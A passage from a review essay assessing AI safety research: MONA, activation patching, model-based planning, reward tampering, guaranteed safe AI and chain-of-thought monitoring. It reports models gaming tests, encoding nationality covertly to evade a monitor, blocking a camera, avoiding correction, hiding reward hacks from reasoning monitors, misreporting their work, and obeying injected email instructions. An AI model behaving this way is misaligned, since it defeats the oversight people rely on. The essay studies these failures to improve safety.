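Sebastian Farquhar, who had earlier worked on Bayesian methods, helped turn the diagrams into a training method. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applied the path test to "delicate" variables that an agent should not try to manipulate. If such a variable no longer influences the reward, the agent has no incentive to control it.

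*MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) then cut the paths that run through an agent's own future. It was aimed at multi-step reward hacking, in which no single step is enough by itself. A person who checks each step may see nothing wrong, and a very capable agent may find plans that no person understands.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on the sum of the current reward and all later ones, so an early action gets credit for a trick that pays off much later. MONA trains each action only on

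current reward + approval

Here approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what the action led to. In the diagram, paths from an action reach the current state, reward and approval, and then stop. Farquhar and colleagues used the path test to prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps whose value the overseer can foresee. They describe the recommender that earns predicted clicks as a special case of MONA.

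They tested MONA on three tasks. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests, many with the same answer, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a hidden set of good tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but its code was better, even though both versions got the same feedback.

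In the second task, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality covertly through the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described a Welsh woman, whom the dataset labelled as an applicant to accept, the summary presented her "very low debt-to-income ratio" as a strength. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary presented her very low disposable income as a concern. Across the dataset, changing nationalities greatly reduced the ordinary model's score and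 left the MONA model's almost unchanged, which showed that only the ordinary model was using nationality.

In one run, the team accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still used the hidden code. The team thinks the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. So removing a monitor's penalty might not make a model's reasoning more open.

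The third task was a grid in which an agent scores one point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points at every step. A camera ends the game once it detects a box going in. An agent that takes the intended route scores 0.90 if the route takes 10 steps. An agent that blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes over 25 steps scores 1.75. Under MONA, the agent loses 0.01 points for the step that blocks the camera and gains no extra approval, so it has no reason to take that step. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the data DeepMind released for a neural network version, the agent cheated in 91.5% of runs with ordinary training and in none with MONA.

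### What MONA costs

The approval has to be based on judgement instead of results. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced approval in the loan task with the outcome of a frozen model's decision, the agent learned the hack again by wording its summaries so that the frozen model acted on nationality. This rules out many convenient ways of automating approval, because they check outcomes.

Heath tried training a model to provide the approval in the camera task. With the best version, the agent never cheated, but it did what it was supposed to do in only 11.9% of runs, compared with 99.9% when approval was perfect. The agents in this pilot trained for at most 3,072 steps, versus roughly a million in the original experiment, so lack of training may explain much of the gap.

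Agents trained with MONA also miss good plans that people do not understand. One of AlphaGo's best moves in its 2016 match first looked like a mistake to expert players. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, because the overseer would not have approved it. How much performance is lost depends on the overseer. They prove that the agent would lose none if the overseer could perfectly judge the long-term value of every action, and that it would be at least as good as an expert if the overseer could judge how well the expert would do after each action.

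MONA does not stop hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned a stored answer, and a chatbot could still flatter its user. The inventors do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring and fixing problems as they appear is enough. They intended it for systems whose hacks people could no longer detect.

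RLHF for chatbots is already close to MONA, since people usually rate one reply at a time. The difference matters more as developers train agents on long tasks and reward them for the final result. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe MONA as a strategy their team at Google DeepMind is exploring, but do not list it among the work that has reached Google's products.

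### Changing a network from the inside

Interpretability researchers instead used causal inference to test which parts of a network affect its output. They commonly studied a network by training a small classifier, or probe, to read some fact from its internal values. If the probe can tell whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, the network must contain that information. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* that a probe's success does not show whether the network uses the information. They treated individual neurons and attention heads (components that move information between words) as possible links in a causal chain from input to output, and changed them to see how the output was affected.

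Researchers now call the basic experiment activation patching. An activation is a value that a network computes internally while processing an input. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the procedure with two prompts:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and word position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run.
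4. Measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

Suppose the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome" is 4 in the first run and −4 in the second. If the difference is 1 in the patched run, replacing this one activation has closed 5 of the 8 points between the two runs, so the activation carries much of the information about which city to name. If the difference stays at −4, the information must be elsewhere. Researchers repeat the experiment across layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

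Experiments on neural networks provide far better evidence than causal inference usually has to work with. A researcher can run the same network as often as necessary and change exactly one thing each time, whereas a hospital cannot treat the same patient both with and without a drug. Changing only one thing also avoids the confounding that occurs when, for example, doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients.

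The main difficulty is the number of runs. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, so testing each one at ten word positions takes 1,440 runs for every pair of prompts. Larger models have many more components. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer runs, attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once. Researchers then check the most promising components by patching them individually.

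*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes how later researchers used variants of the technique to locate where models store facts and to follow particular routes between components. In circuit-tracing work published in March 2025, Anthropic researchers built a more readable substitute for parts of a language model, used it to map the steps behind a single answer, and then checked the map by changing activations in the original model. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the map suggested that the model identified Texas before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the internal signal for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

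### Does the network follow a given algorithm?

Patching can show where a network stores some information, while causal abstraction can test a fuller explanation of how the network computes an answer. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger et al., 2021) sets out the method, using the example of a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third.

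To test this, a researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6. In the second run, the activation that supposedly holds the sum of the first two numbers should represent 9. The researcher copies that activation into the first run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer 9 + 3 = 12. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

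A network rarely stores a quantity like this sum in a single neuron, so researchers search for a mathematical map between its activations and the steps of the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, it can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions.

They demonstrated this with a standard task for language models, in which the model should predict "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Language models with random weights could not do the task at all, but with a flexible enough map they scored 100% for following an algorithm that solves it, because the map itself was in effect carrying out the algorithm.

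Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps. This makes a high score meaningful, but there is good evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which linear maps would miss. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be.

### Where patching misleads

Patching one component at a time can miss important components if others can take over their role. Suppose either of two attention heads is enough to produce the right answer. Disabling one head in a working run doesn't change the answer, so its measured effect is 0. Restoring one head in a run where both are disabled brings back the right answer, so its measured effect is 1. Both measurements are correct, but a researcher who only disabled the heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

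When researchers disable the heads in GPT-2 small that normally supply the name "Mary", backup heads take over, although patching the backups individually shows little effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual measurement mixes a component's own effect with its interactions with the rest of the model. That measurement estimates the natural indirect effect, the same quantity that defines a control incentive in an influence diagram.

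Researchers ranked attention heads twice, first by disabling each one in a working run and then by restoring each one in a failing run. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed by one small change, such as singular to plural. On a task involving names, the correlation fell as low as 0.15 in a larger version of GPT-2. In GPT-2 small, disabling all 144 heads did less damage on that task than disabling only the 26 thought to perform it.

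Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain that patching one place at a time generally cannot show whether an effect measured in one experiment still holds when another part of the network changes, because the experiment never changes two things together. When they changed two attention heads together in GPT-2 small, the effect of the later one moved by a median of only 2.62%. The usual assumption that the effect still holds was therefore safe in that case, but researchers could not have known this without checking.

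Explanations may also hold only for some inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting where an explanation works and where it fails instead of giving one overall score. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Pearl's levels to argue that a patching experiment supports claims about the average effect of a change on the prompts tested, but that researchers often claim more. Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims.

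These problems matter a great deal for safety because checking whether a model is deceiving its users requires an explanation that holds in rare situations, including ones where the model behaves differently than in tests. An explanation that misses a backup mechanism could make a dangerous model look safe.

### Verdict

The claim that causal influence diagrams would help people design safer agents is untested, although it has progressed further than most predictions from the period. Everitt and colleagues expected the diagrams to expose bad incentives and suggest better training methods. MONA, one such method, prevented reward hacking in three artificial tasks. There is no good evidence that developers train their products this way, and MONA's inventors think the systems it is meant for do not need it yet. A convincing trial would use long, realistic tasks and human approval, and measure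 how much useful work the agent still did.

Activation patching has succeeded as a research tool, but its value for safety is untested. Finding the component behind a behaviour does not prevent the behaviour, and nobody has shown that patching reduced a failure in a deployed model. Shah and Farquhar report that their team's interpretability research contributed to Google's defences against misuse through probes rather than patching. Probes detect information in a model without showing whether the model uses it, and this weakness led Vig and colleagues to causal methods. A probe can still be useful for flagging misuse if the information it detects reliably accompanies misuse.

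Patching relies on the same mathematics of interventions as the better-known prediction that causal inference would produce models that generalise, but it has a different goal and leaves the model's training unchanged, so it does not support that prediction. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, the first version of a paper by Vig and colleagues, deserves credit for proposing the use that caught on, in April 2020, with gender bias as the example. Someone who learned causal inference in those years to make AI safer would have found it useful, though probably for examining networks rather than training them.

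## Model-based reinforcement learning

MONA makes an agent safer by limiting how far ahead its training rewards it for looking. Another proposal from the period, model-based reinforcement learning, went the other way and had the agent plan with a world model before it acts. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* claims four advantages for this design:

- The agent can discover unacceptable outcomes while planning, instead of by causing them.
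- People can give feedback on outcomes that have not happened yet.
- The agent can adapt faster when its reward model changes.
- The agent has no incentive to tamper with its reward.

These advantages depend on a reward model that stays accurate in situations the agent has never visited. In their 2018 plan, Leike and colleagues were cautious about achieving this, warning that a generated video of an unfamiliar situation might leave out important details or make no sense to the person judging it.

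### Planning with a world model

A model-free agent learns which actions have paid off in the past, so it finds out that a floor is slippery by falling. A model-based agent can instead repeat these steps:

1. It observes the current state of the world.
2. It generates many possible sequences of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that each sequence would lead to.
4. The reward model scores those states, and the agent adds up the scores.
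5. The agent carries out the first part of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again.

In symbols, it looks for the actions a that maximise

Σ_t γ^t r(ŝ_t), where ŝ_(t+1) = f(ŝ_t, a_t)

Here f is the world model, r is the reward model, ŝ is a predicted state, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a wet floor in 5 seconds or go round it in 20. It earns 10 points for the delivery, loses 0.1 points a second, and loses 50 points if it falls, even if it then gets up and finishes. If the world model predicts a 30% chance of falling, then, ignoring γ, crossing has an expected value of 10 − 0.5 − 15 = −5.5 points and going round has a value of 10 − 2 = 8, so the robot takes the longer route without ever having fallen.

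If the owners of a model-based robot later decide to keep it out of one corridor, they can lower the reward for entering that corridor, and the robot will take the change into account the next time it plans. A model-free robot relies on action values it learned from the old rewards, so it needs more training before it adjusts.

Errors accumulate over a long plan. If each predicted step has an independent 1% chance of a serious mistake, a plan of 100 steps has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Planning again after every few steps limits this, provided the steps already taken do no harm.

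The search also favours plans that the model overrates. If 100 plans are equally good but the model's estimates are typically off by one point, the best-looking plan will seem about 2.5 points better than it is. Reward hacking works in much the same way, and a more thorough search makes it worse.

### The argument about tampering

A certain series of moves in the video game Super Mario World lets a player run arbitrary code, so a capable agent could in theory tamper with its reward by programming itself a higher score.

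*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses a remedy that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code. The agent should score every predicted future with its current reward function, even if that function would have changed by then. For example, an agent that currently gets one point for each diamond it collects would score each future by the number of diamonds it would collect.

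| Action | Predicted result | Score under the future reward function | Score under the current reward function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collect diamonds | Three diamonds, reward function unchanged | 3 | 3 |
| Rewrite the reward function | No diamonds, but 100 points for doing nothing | 100 | 0 |

An ordinary agent compares a reward of 3 for collecting the diamonds with 100 for rewriting its reward function, so it rewrites the function. An agent that evaluates both options with its current function gives rewriting a value of 0 and collects the diamonds, even though it can foresee that rewriting would bring a large reward.

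But the same reasoning can lead an agent to resist correction. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, the designers want diamonds but have accidentally rewarded rocks, and they correct the mistake if the agent walks past the user. Suppose the agent could collect three rocks and foresees that the correction would make it stop collecting them. Under its current reward function, passing the user scores 0 and avoiding the user scores 3, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

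One solution is for the agent to plan as if its current reward function would govern all its future actions. It then expects to lose nothing by meeting the user, so it doesn't avoid the correction and ends up collecting diamonds. But this agent also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental damage. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the better design depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let people change it.

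They also consider an agent that treats the right reward function as unknown and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Such an agent would visit the user as soon as possible, though it might also interrogate people forcefully to learn what they want. Designers would have to specify how feedback relates to people's real wishes, because the agent never observes those wishes directly and so cannot learn the relation from its own data.

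The argument also assumes that the reward function cannot directly affect the rest of the world. If other people or agents can read the function, an agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The argument does not rule out tampering with the function's inputs either. If the function counts diamonds in a camera image, the agent can get a high score from the current function by taping a photograph of diamonds over the lens. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem with its own solutions. And if the current function is wrong, the agent will still pursue what it rewards.

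### Learning from imagined behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, tested whether people could teach an agent about dangers it had never met. Jan Leike and Shane Legg, who had co-written the 2018 plan, were among the researchers. Their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), has four steps:

1. A world model learns from recorded behaviour, which was mostly random in these experiments.
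2. An optimiser invents new behaviour. It looks for sequences that make an ensemble of reward models disagree, that get a very high or very low predicted reward, or that differ from earlier examples.
3. A user labels each moment as good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward models learn from the labels. The last two steps repeat until the user is satisfied.
4. The agent plans with the world model and the learned reward.

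Sequences with a high predicted reward are useful because some turn out to be reward hacking, which the user can correct before the agent acts. The method also avoids a limit that Clarke had found in active learning, where a selection rule cannot choose informative behaviour that never occurs.

The optimiser maximises the usefulness of a sequence plus λ times the logarithm of its probability under the world model. A smaller λ allows less realistic sequences, which may be more informative.

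Reddy and colleagues ran experiments on three tasks, using a program that knew the true rewards in place of a human user. The first task was to classify handwritten digits from 0 to 4 when the training environment contained only 5 to 9. In the second, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It started near the goal in training and near the trap in the test. The third was a car racing game.

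On the map, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods trained only on feedback about real behaviour never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) shows that the ReQueST agent reached the goal in roughly 60% to 80% of trials, so it sometimes stayed safe without finishing the task. In the racing game, its reward peaked near 1,700, while the other methods stayed below 1,000.

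The result on the map is weaker evidence about world models than it seems. The experiment used a λ of zero, which let the optimiser generate queries about any position, even one the agent could not have reached according to the world model. Reddy and colleagues designed the task as a sanity check and expected the method to fail if it kept to the world model's predictions. The racing game is better evidence because the method did best there when it kept to those predictions.

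### The test in three dimensions

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated user with paid contractors and the map with a three-dimensional arena. The agent had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button.

Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena, and the world model learned from their recordings to predict video. Judging simulated behaviour took only ten hours. For each short clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how well things were going from moment to moment. To choose its actions, the agent simulated 128 random sequences of 100 steps, carried out the first half of the best one and planned again.

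In one version of the task the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

| Agent | Apples eaten, out of three | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random movement | 1 | Fell in about half of the test episodes |
| Model-free reinforcement learning | 3 | Fell more than 900 times before learning not to |
| ReQueST | 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than the model-free agent |

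All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes contractors made while exploring. Removing the recordings of these falls from the data did not significantly change how safe the trained agent was, so the agent did not need examples of falls. But it ate fewer apples than the model-free agent, and the goal in the 2018 plan was to find safety methods that did not reduce performance.

Another version of the task tested tampering. The model-free agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks in the arena. The agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward at the maximum, and barely did the task. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task. However, the researchers had told the contractors to give low scores near the blocks. The experiment shows that people can teach an agent to avoid a kind of tampering they already know about, but it doesn't test whether planning removes the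 incentive to tamper.

Rahtz and colleagues describe several other limits. People have to be able to recognise danger, and future systems might tamper in ways nobody notices. People also need some warning. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it lets go, so there are few nearly unsafe states for people to mark. Collecting enough recordings may also be impractical if only a few experts can explore safely, as in helicopter aerobatics. The team left tests on real robots for later.

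### Planning without a separate world model

World models did very well in games. DeepMind's MuZero, announced in 2019, learned to predict the course of Go, chess, shogi and Atari games and used its predictions to search for good moves. Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed Dreamer, which trains on outcomes predicted by its own world model. Its third version collected diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. But MuZero's world model predicts only what the search needs, such as how promising a position is, and its internal states need not correspond to anything a person could look at. An agent can therefore plan very well without showing people predicted outcomes they could judge.

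Language models developed differently. They learn mainly by predicting text and then by reinforcement learning. Theorems suggest that the policy of a sufficiently general agent contains a world model, but language models have no separate component whose predictions developers can inspect.

This affects most of the expected advantages. If planning happens inside the weights, there is no list of predicted outcomes for a reward model to score or a person to reject. When developers change the reward model, they have to retrain the language model, but they can also change its written instructions. That usually works immediately and has met much of the need for quick adaptation.

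The argument about tampering also stops applying, because it concerns an agent that uses its current reward function to compare predicted futures. Reinforcement learning on results strengthens whatever behavior was rewarded. If an agent edits a test file in one attempt out of a thousand and gets full reward for it, training makes such edits more common, regardless of how the agent would have scored them in advance. Gray Swan's tracker of cheating by current agents counts tampering with the scoring system, so the concern was reasonable.

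Many models now write out their reasoning before they act, which brings back part of the original idea. If an agent writes that it will delete a shared file to free up space, a person or another model can stop it first. But training does not require the text to include accurate predictions of consequences, and the text may leave out what determines the agent's choice. Monitoring the text is therefore a weaker safeguard than scoring every outcome the agent considers.

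Separate world models are meanwhile being used again to train and test agents. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a person or an agent can explore for a few minutes. Dreamer 4, also from 2025, learned from recorded play to collect diamonds in Minecraft, without practising in the game itself. In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind used a video model to predict how robot control systems would behave, including in scenes designed to expose unsafe behaviour, and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. In February 2026, the self-driving taxi company Waymo announced a world model, based on Genie 3, that it uses to simulate rare events on the road.

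In this work, as in ReQueST, a system can make mistakes in an environment simulated by a world model before making them in the real world. But testers mostly use these world models to examine a finished system, which then acts without using them.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024), which Yoshua Bengio co-wrote, gives the world model a more demanding job. It proposes that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees based on three components:

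- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The specification for an electricity grid might require the chance of a major blackout in the next year to be below one in 10,000. The verifier would have to prove that the AI controller meets this requirement before anyone switched it on. ReQueST used a neural network as its world model, and nobody checked what the network had learned except by looking at its videos. Such a guarantee requires a world model that experts can examine much more closely.

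Finding a proof can be very hard even when checking it is easy. Suppose a controller halves the grid's deviation from its target frequency, x, every second. The quantity x² then falls to a quarter of its value every second, which proves that any deviation dies away. For a complicated system, people may be unable to work out such a quantity by hand, but a neural network could propose one and a small, trusted program could check it, so the network's reliability would matter much less.

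Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks it. Nine teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

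In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI systems to use its tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in the updated programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million moved from this work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before.

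According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, although existing projects will finish. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents. The programme ends in 2027.

Software suits this approach because its rules are already written down. Proofs are also harder to cheat than automatic tests, because they have to cover every possible input. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with a proof of correctness. But a firewall needs a far simpler world model than an electricity grid, so success would be only weak evidence that people can model the physical world well enough to guarantee an agent's safety.

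### Does the model match the world?

Checking a plan against a world model can show that the plan is safe only if the model is accurate. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that guaranteed safe AI moves the problem instead of solving it, because its supporters still have to show that the world model matches reality. His example is a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Biologists do not know what much of the body's own genetic material does, and he thinks such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

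*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson, similarly argues that a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions even if it had complete rules for physics, chemistry and biology, which nobody has.

The chance that the model is wrong can easily exceed the risk that a proof allows. Suppose a proof limits the chance of disaster to one in a million if the model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. Without knowing how the system behaves in that case, nobody can guarantee an overall risk below about 1%.

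Supporters reply that a model can be useful without being exact. Engineers can prove that an aircraft's controls remain stable in any wind up to a certain speed without predicting the wind. Cryptographers routinely prove that a system is secure under stated assumptions, which others can then examine. A model can also describe a range of possibilities wide enough to include the truth, although this means rejecting some safe plans.

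Operators can also watch for signs that the model is wrong. Ammann wants systems to compare their observations with what the model allows, and describes designs in which a simpler backup controller can take over. For example, if an electricity grid's frequency moved outside the predicted range, the AI controller would hand control to the backup before doing anything else.

These replies are convincing for machines with a limited set of actions and a safe state to fall back on. Formally verified software has withstood expert attacks on real systems, including a helicopter that carries people. The replies are much weaker for an assistant that talks to millions of people, because nobody has a model of how its advice changes their beliefs, and no instrument would promptly show that such a model had failed. Hatfield-Dodds also supports formal verification as one method among several, so the main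 disagreement is over how much of an advanced system's behaviour it could ever cover.

### Verdict

Reward tampering now happens in practice, so the claim about that problem has held up. The claims about the method have fared differently.

| Expected advantage | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding unacceptable outcomes while planning | Untested | ReQueST made simulated agents safer, but nobody has shown this for a large general model. |
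| Asking people about outcomes that have not happened | Untested | It worked with human contractors in a simple arena, and current world models could make harder trials possible. |
| Adapting quickly to a new reward model | Faded | Developers change a language model's instructions instead, which is simpler. |
| Removing the incentive to tamper | Untested | The argument holds under its assumptions, but it does not cover agents that learn from the rewards they receive. |

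These claims rested on the expectation that advanced agents would plan with a separate world model, which has faded for language models. Guaranteed safe AI is untested because nobody has yet placed a powerful general agent under such a guarantee. The original idea is most likely to succeed in robots and self-driving cars. Their developers already have detailed world models, and a fall or a collision is much easier to recognise in a predicted video than bad advice is in a conversation.

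## The research that came to carry safety work, and who had named it

There is no good evidence that leading developers rely on any of the five subfields as a main way to make their models safe. But most research directions achieve little, so this record is hard to judge without a comparison. Developers rely on several other methods, some of which were on the lists from 2018 to 2020.

### What developers use now

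Developers describe their safety work in the system cards, also called model cards, that they publish with new models. Companies are describing their own products in these cards, but the cards are a fair guide to where they put their effort.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 90 pages. About one page covers how Google trained the model, and about 35 assess whether people could misuse it for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. Other parts cover filters that run while the model is in use, account monitoring, tests by outside organisations, and "AI control" (watching and restricting the model's own actions in case it misbehaves). xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a simpler combination of safety training, a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation) and measures against requests designed to get around the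 safeguards.

RLHF is still a standard part of training, but it may contribute less to safety than its fame suggests. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, researchers took a version of Gemini that had only learned to predict text and gave it supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers. Most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from text prediction and SFT, not from reinforcement learning. This surprised the researchers, who warn that it may not hold for other companies' models or later versions of Gemini.

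Learning from example answers is a form of imitation learning, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* discusses as an alternative to reward models. Leike and colleagues doubted that imitation would be competitive in the long run, because an imitator can hardly outperform the people it copies, but they thought it might still produce useful research assistants. If the Gemini result is typical, imitation has done more for safety than they expected.

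Developers also train models on written principles. Anthropic introduced the best-known version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. The model writes an answer, criticises it using a principle such as avoiding harm, rewrites it and learns from the new version. It then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replace human ones in training the reward model. OpenAI later taught its reasoning models the text of its safety rules so that they could consult the rules before answering. The 2018 plan had already proposed feedback in words and using earlier agents to help judge later ones, but nobody had combined them in this way.

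Evaluations of dangerous behaviour have grown the most. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* assesses the risk of sabotage by the company's model Claude Opus 4. The report leaves out most evidence from after the model's release so that the same argument can apply to similar models later. Such evaluations can affect what a company does. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude 4 You* (2025), praises Anthropic for publishing its models' worst behaviour and for applying stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, to Opus 4.

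Leike and colleagues had proposed something similar, which they called "safety certificates", meaning evidence that would convince an outsider to trust a system. One of their examples was a score on a secret set of tests held by a third party. In April 2026, Barrett and co-workers (2026) published an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a model was incapable of scheming. But the 2018 plan mainly concerned whether an agent would do what its user wanted. Much of today's testing measures what a model could do for a user with bad intentions, which was of little concern with agents that played Atari games.

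| Method in use | Named by 2020? | What was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF | Yes, on most lists | Its main use on models that had already learned from human writing |
| Training on written principles | In part, by Leike and colleagues | A model judging its own answers against written rules |
| Adversarial testing | Yes, by Leike and colleagues, Open Philanthropy and Steinhardt | Little |
| Evaluations of dangerous behaviour | In part, by Leike and colleagues | Tests of help with weapons and cyberattacks |
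| Interpretability | Yes, by Open Philanthropy and Steinhardt, among others | Little |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | In part, by Leike and colleagues | Models that reason at length in words before they act |

### What natural language was supposed to do

Leike and colleagues expected natural language to help in several ways, and most of those expectations have held up. First, they expected it to make feedback easier to give, since telling an agent that you want coffee at eight every morning is much easier than making coffee at eight for several days while it watches. They planned to translate such sentences into the rigid format that a reward model needed, but language models made the translation unnecessary.

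They also thought language might help models generalise, because truly unfamiliar inputs would be rare if the training data covered the range of possible paragraphs densely enough. Current models do cope with most of what people type, but attackers still find wordings that get past the safety training.

Leike and colleagues wanted agents to receive instructions through a separate channel from their observations, which would make the instructions harder to fake. That expectation has gone badly wrong, because language models read both as one stream of text. An assistant that opens an email telling it to forward the user's last ten messages to a stranger may therefore obey. xAI acknowledges that earlier versions of Grok were easy to hijack this way.

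### Monitoring written reasoning

The last hope was that language would make agents easier to understand. Leike and colleagues added that developers would probably have to train agents for this "without producing rationalizations". They also suggested splitting an agent into one part that writes a plan, which a person can read and approve, and another that carries it out.

Models now write out their reasoning before they act, and monitoring that reasoning partly fulfils this hope. But in the 2018 design the second part worked from the approved plan, whereas a language model's actions can differ from its written reasoning.

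Google found by accident that a model's written reasoning can easily stop matching its behavior. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

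Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the same run. If those signs track the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who counted only suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, talk about hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in such talk. The run was small and not part of any released model. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

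Leaving the reasoning alone does not solve the whole problem. *Why do models task game*, which mainly examines DeepSeek v4 Pro, describes models that misreported their work although their reasoning contained no plan to deceive. A typical line was "Let me summarize what I've done." Models that cheated more on tasks also tended to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a nonexistent software tool. This may point to a general habit of bluffing, which a monitor that looks for plans to deceive would miss.

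Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a test of this ability, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test did not exist yet.

The hope about readable agents has therefore held up in a different form, but with a serious weakness. At the start of Google's run, the model's text mentioned nearly nine in ten of its hacks, so a monitor had a good chance of catching them. This depends on developers avoiding training that removes these mentions, a problem that the 2018 warning about rationalisations anticipated.

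### The rest of the 2018 list

Eight of the ten approaches in the 2018 chart lie outside the five subfields.

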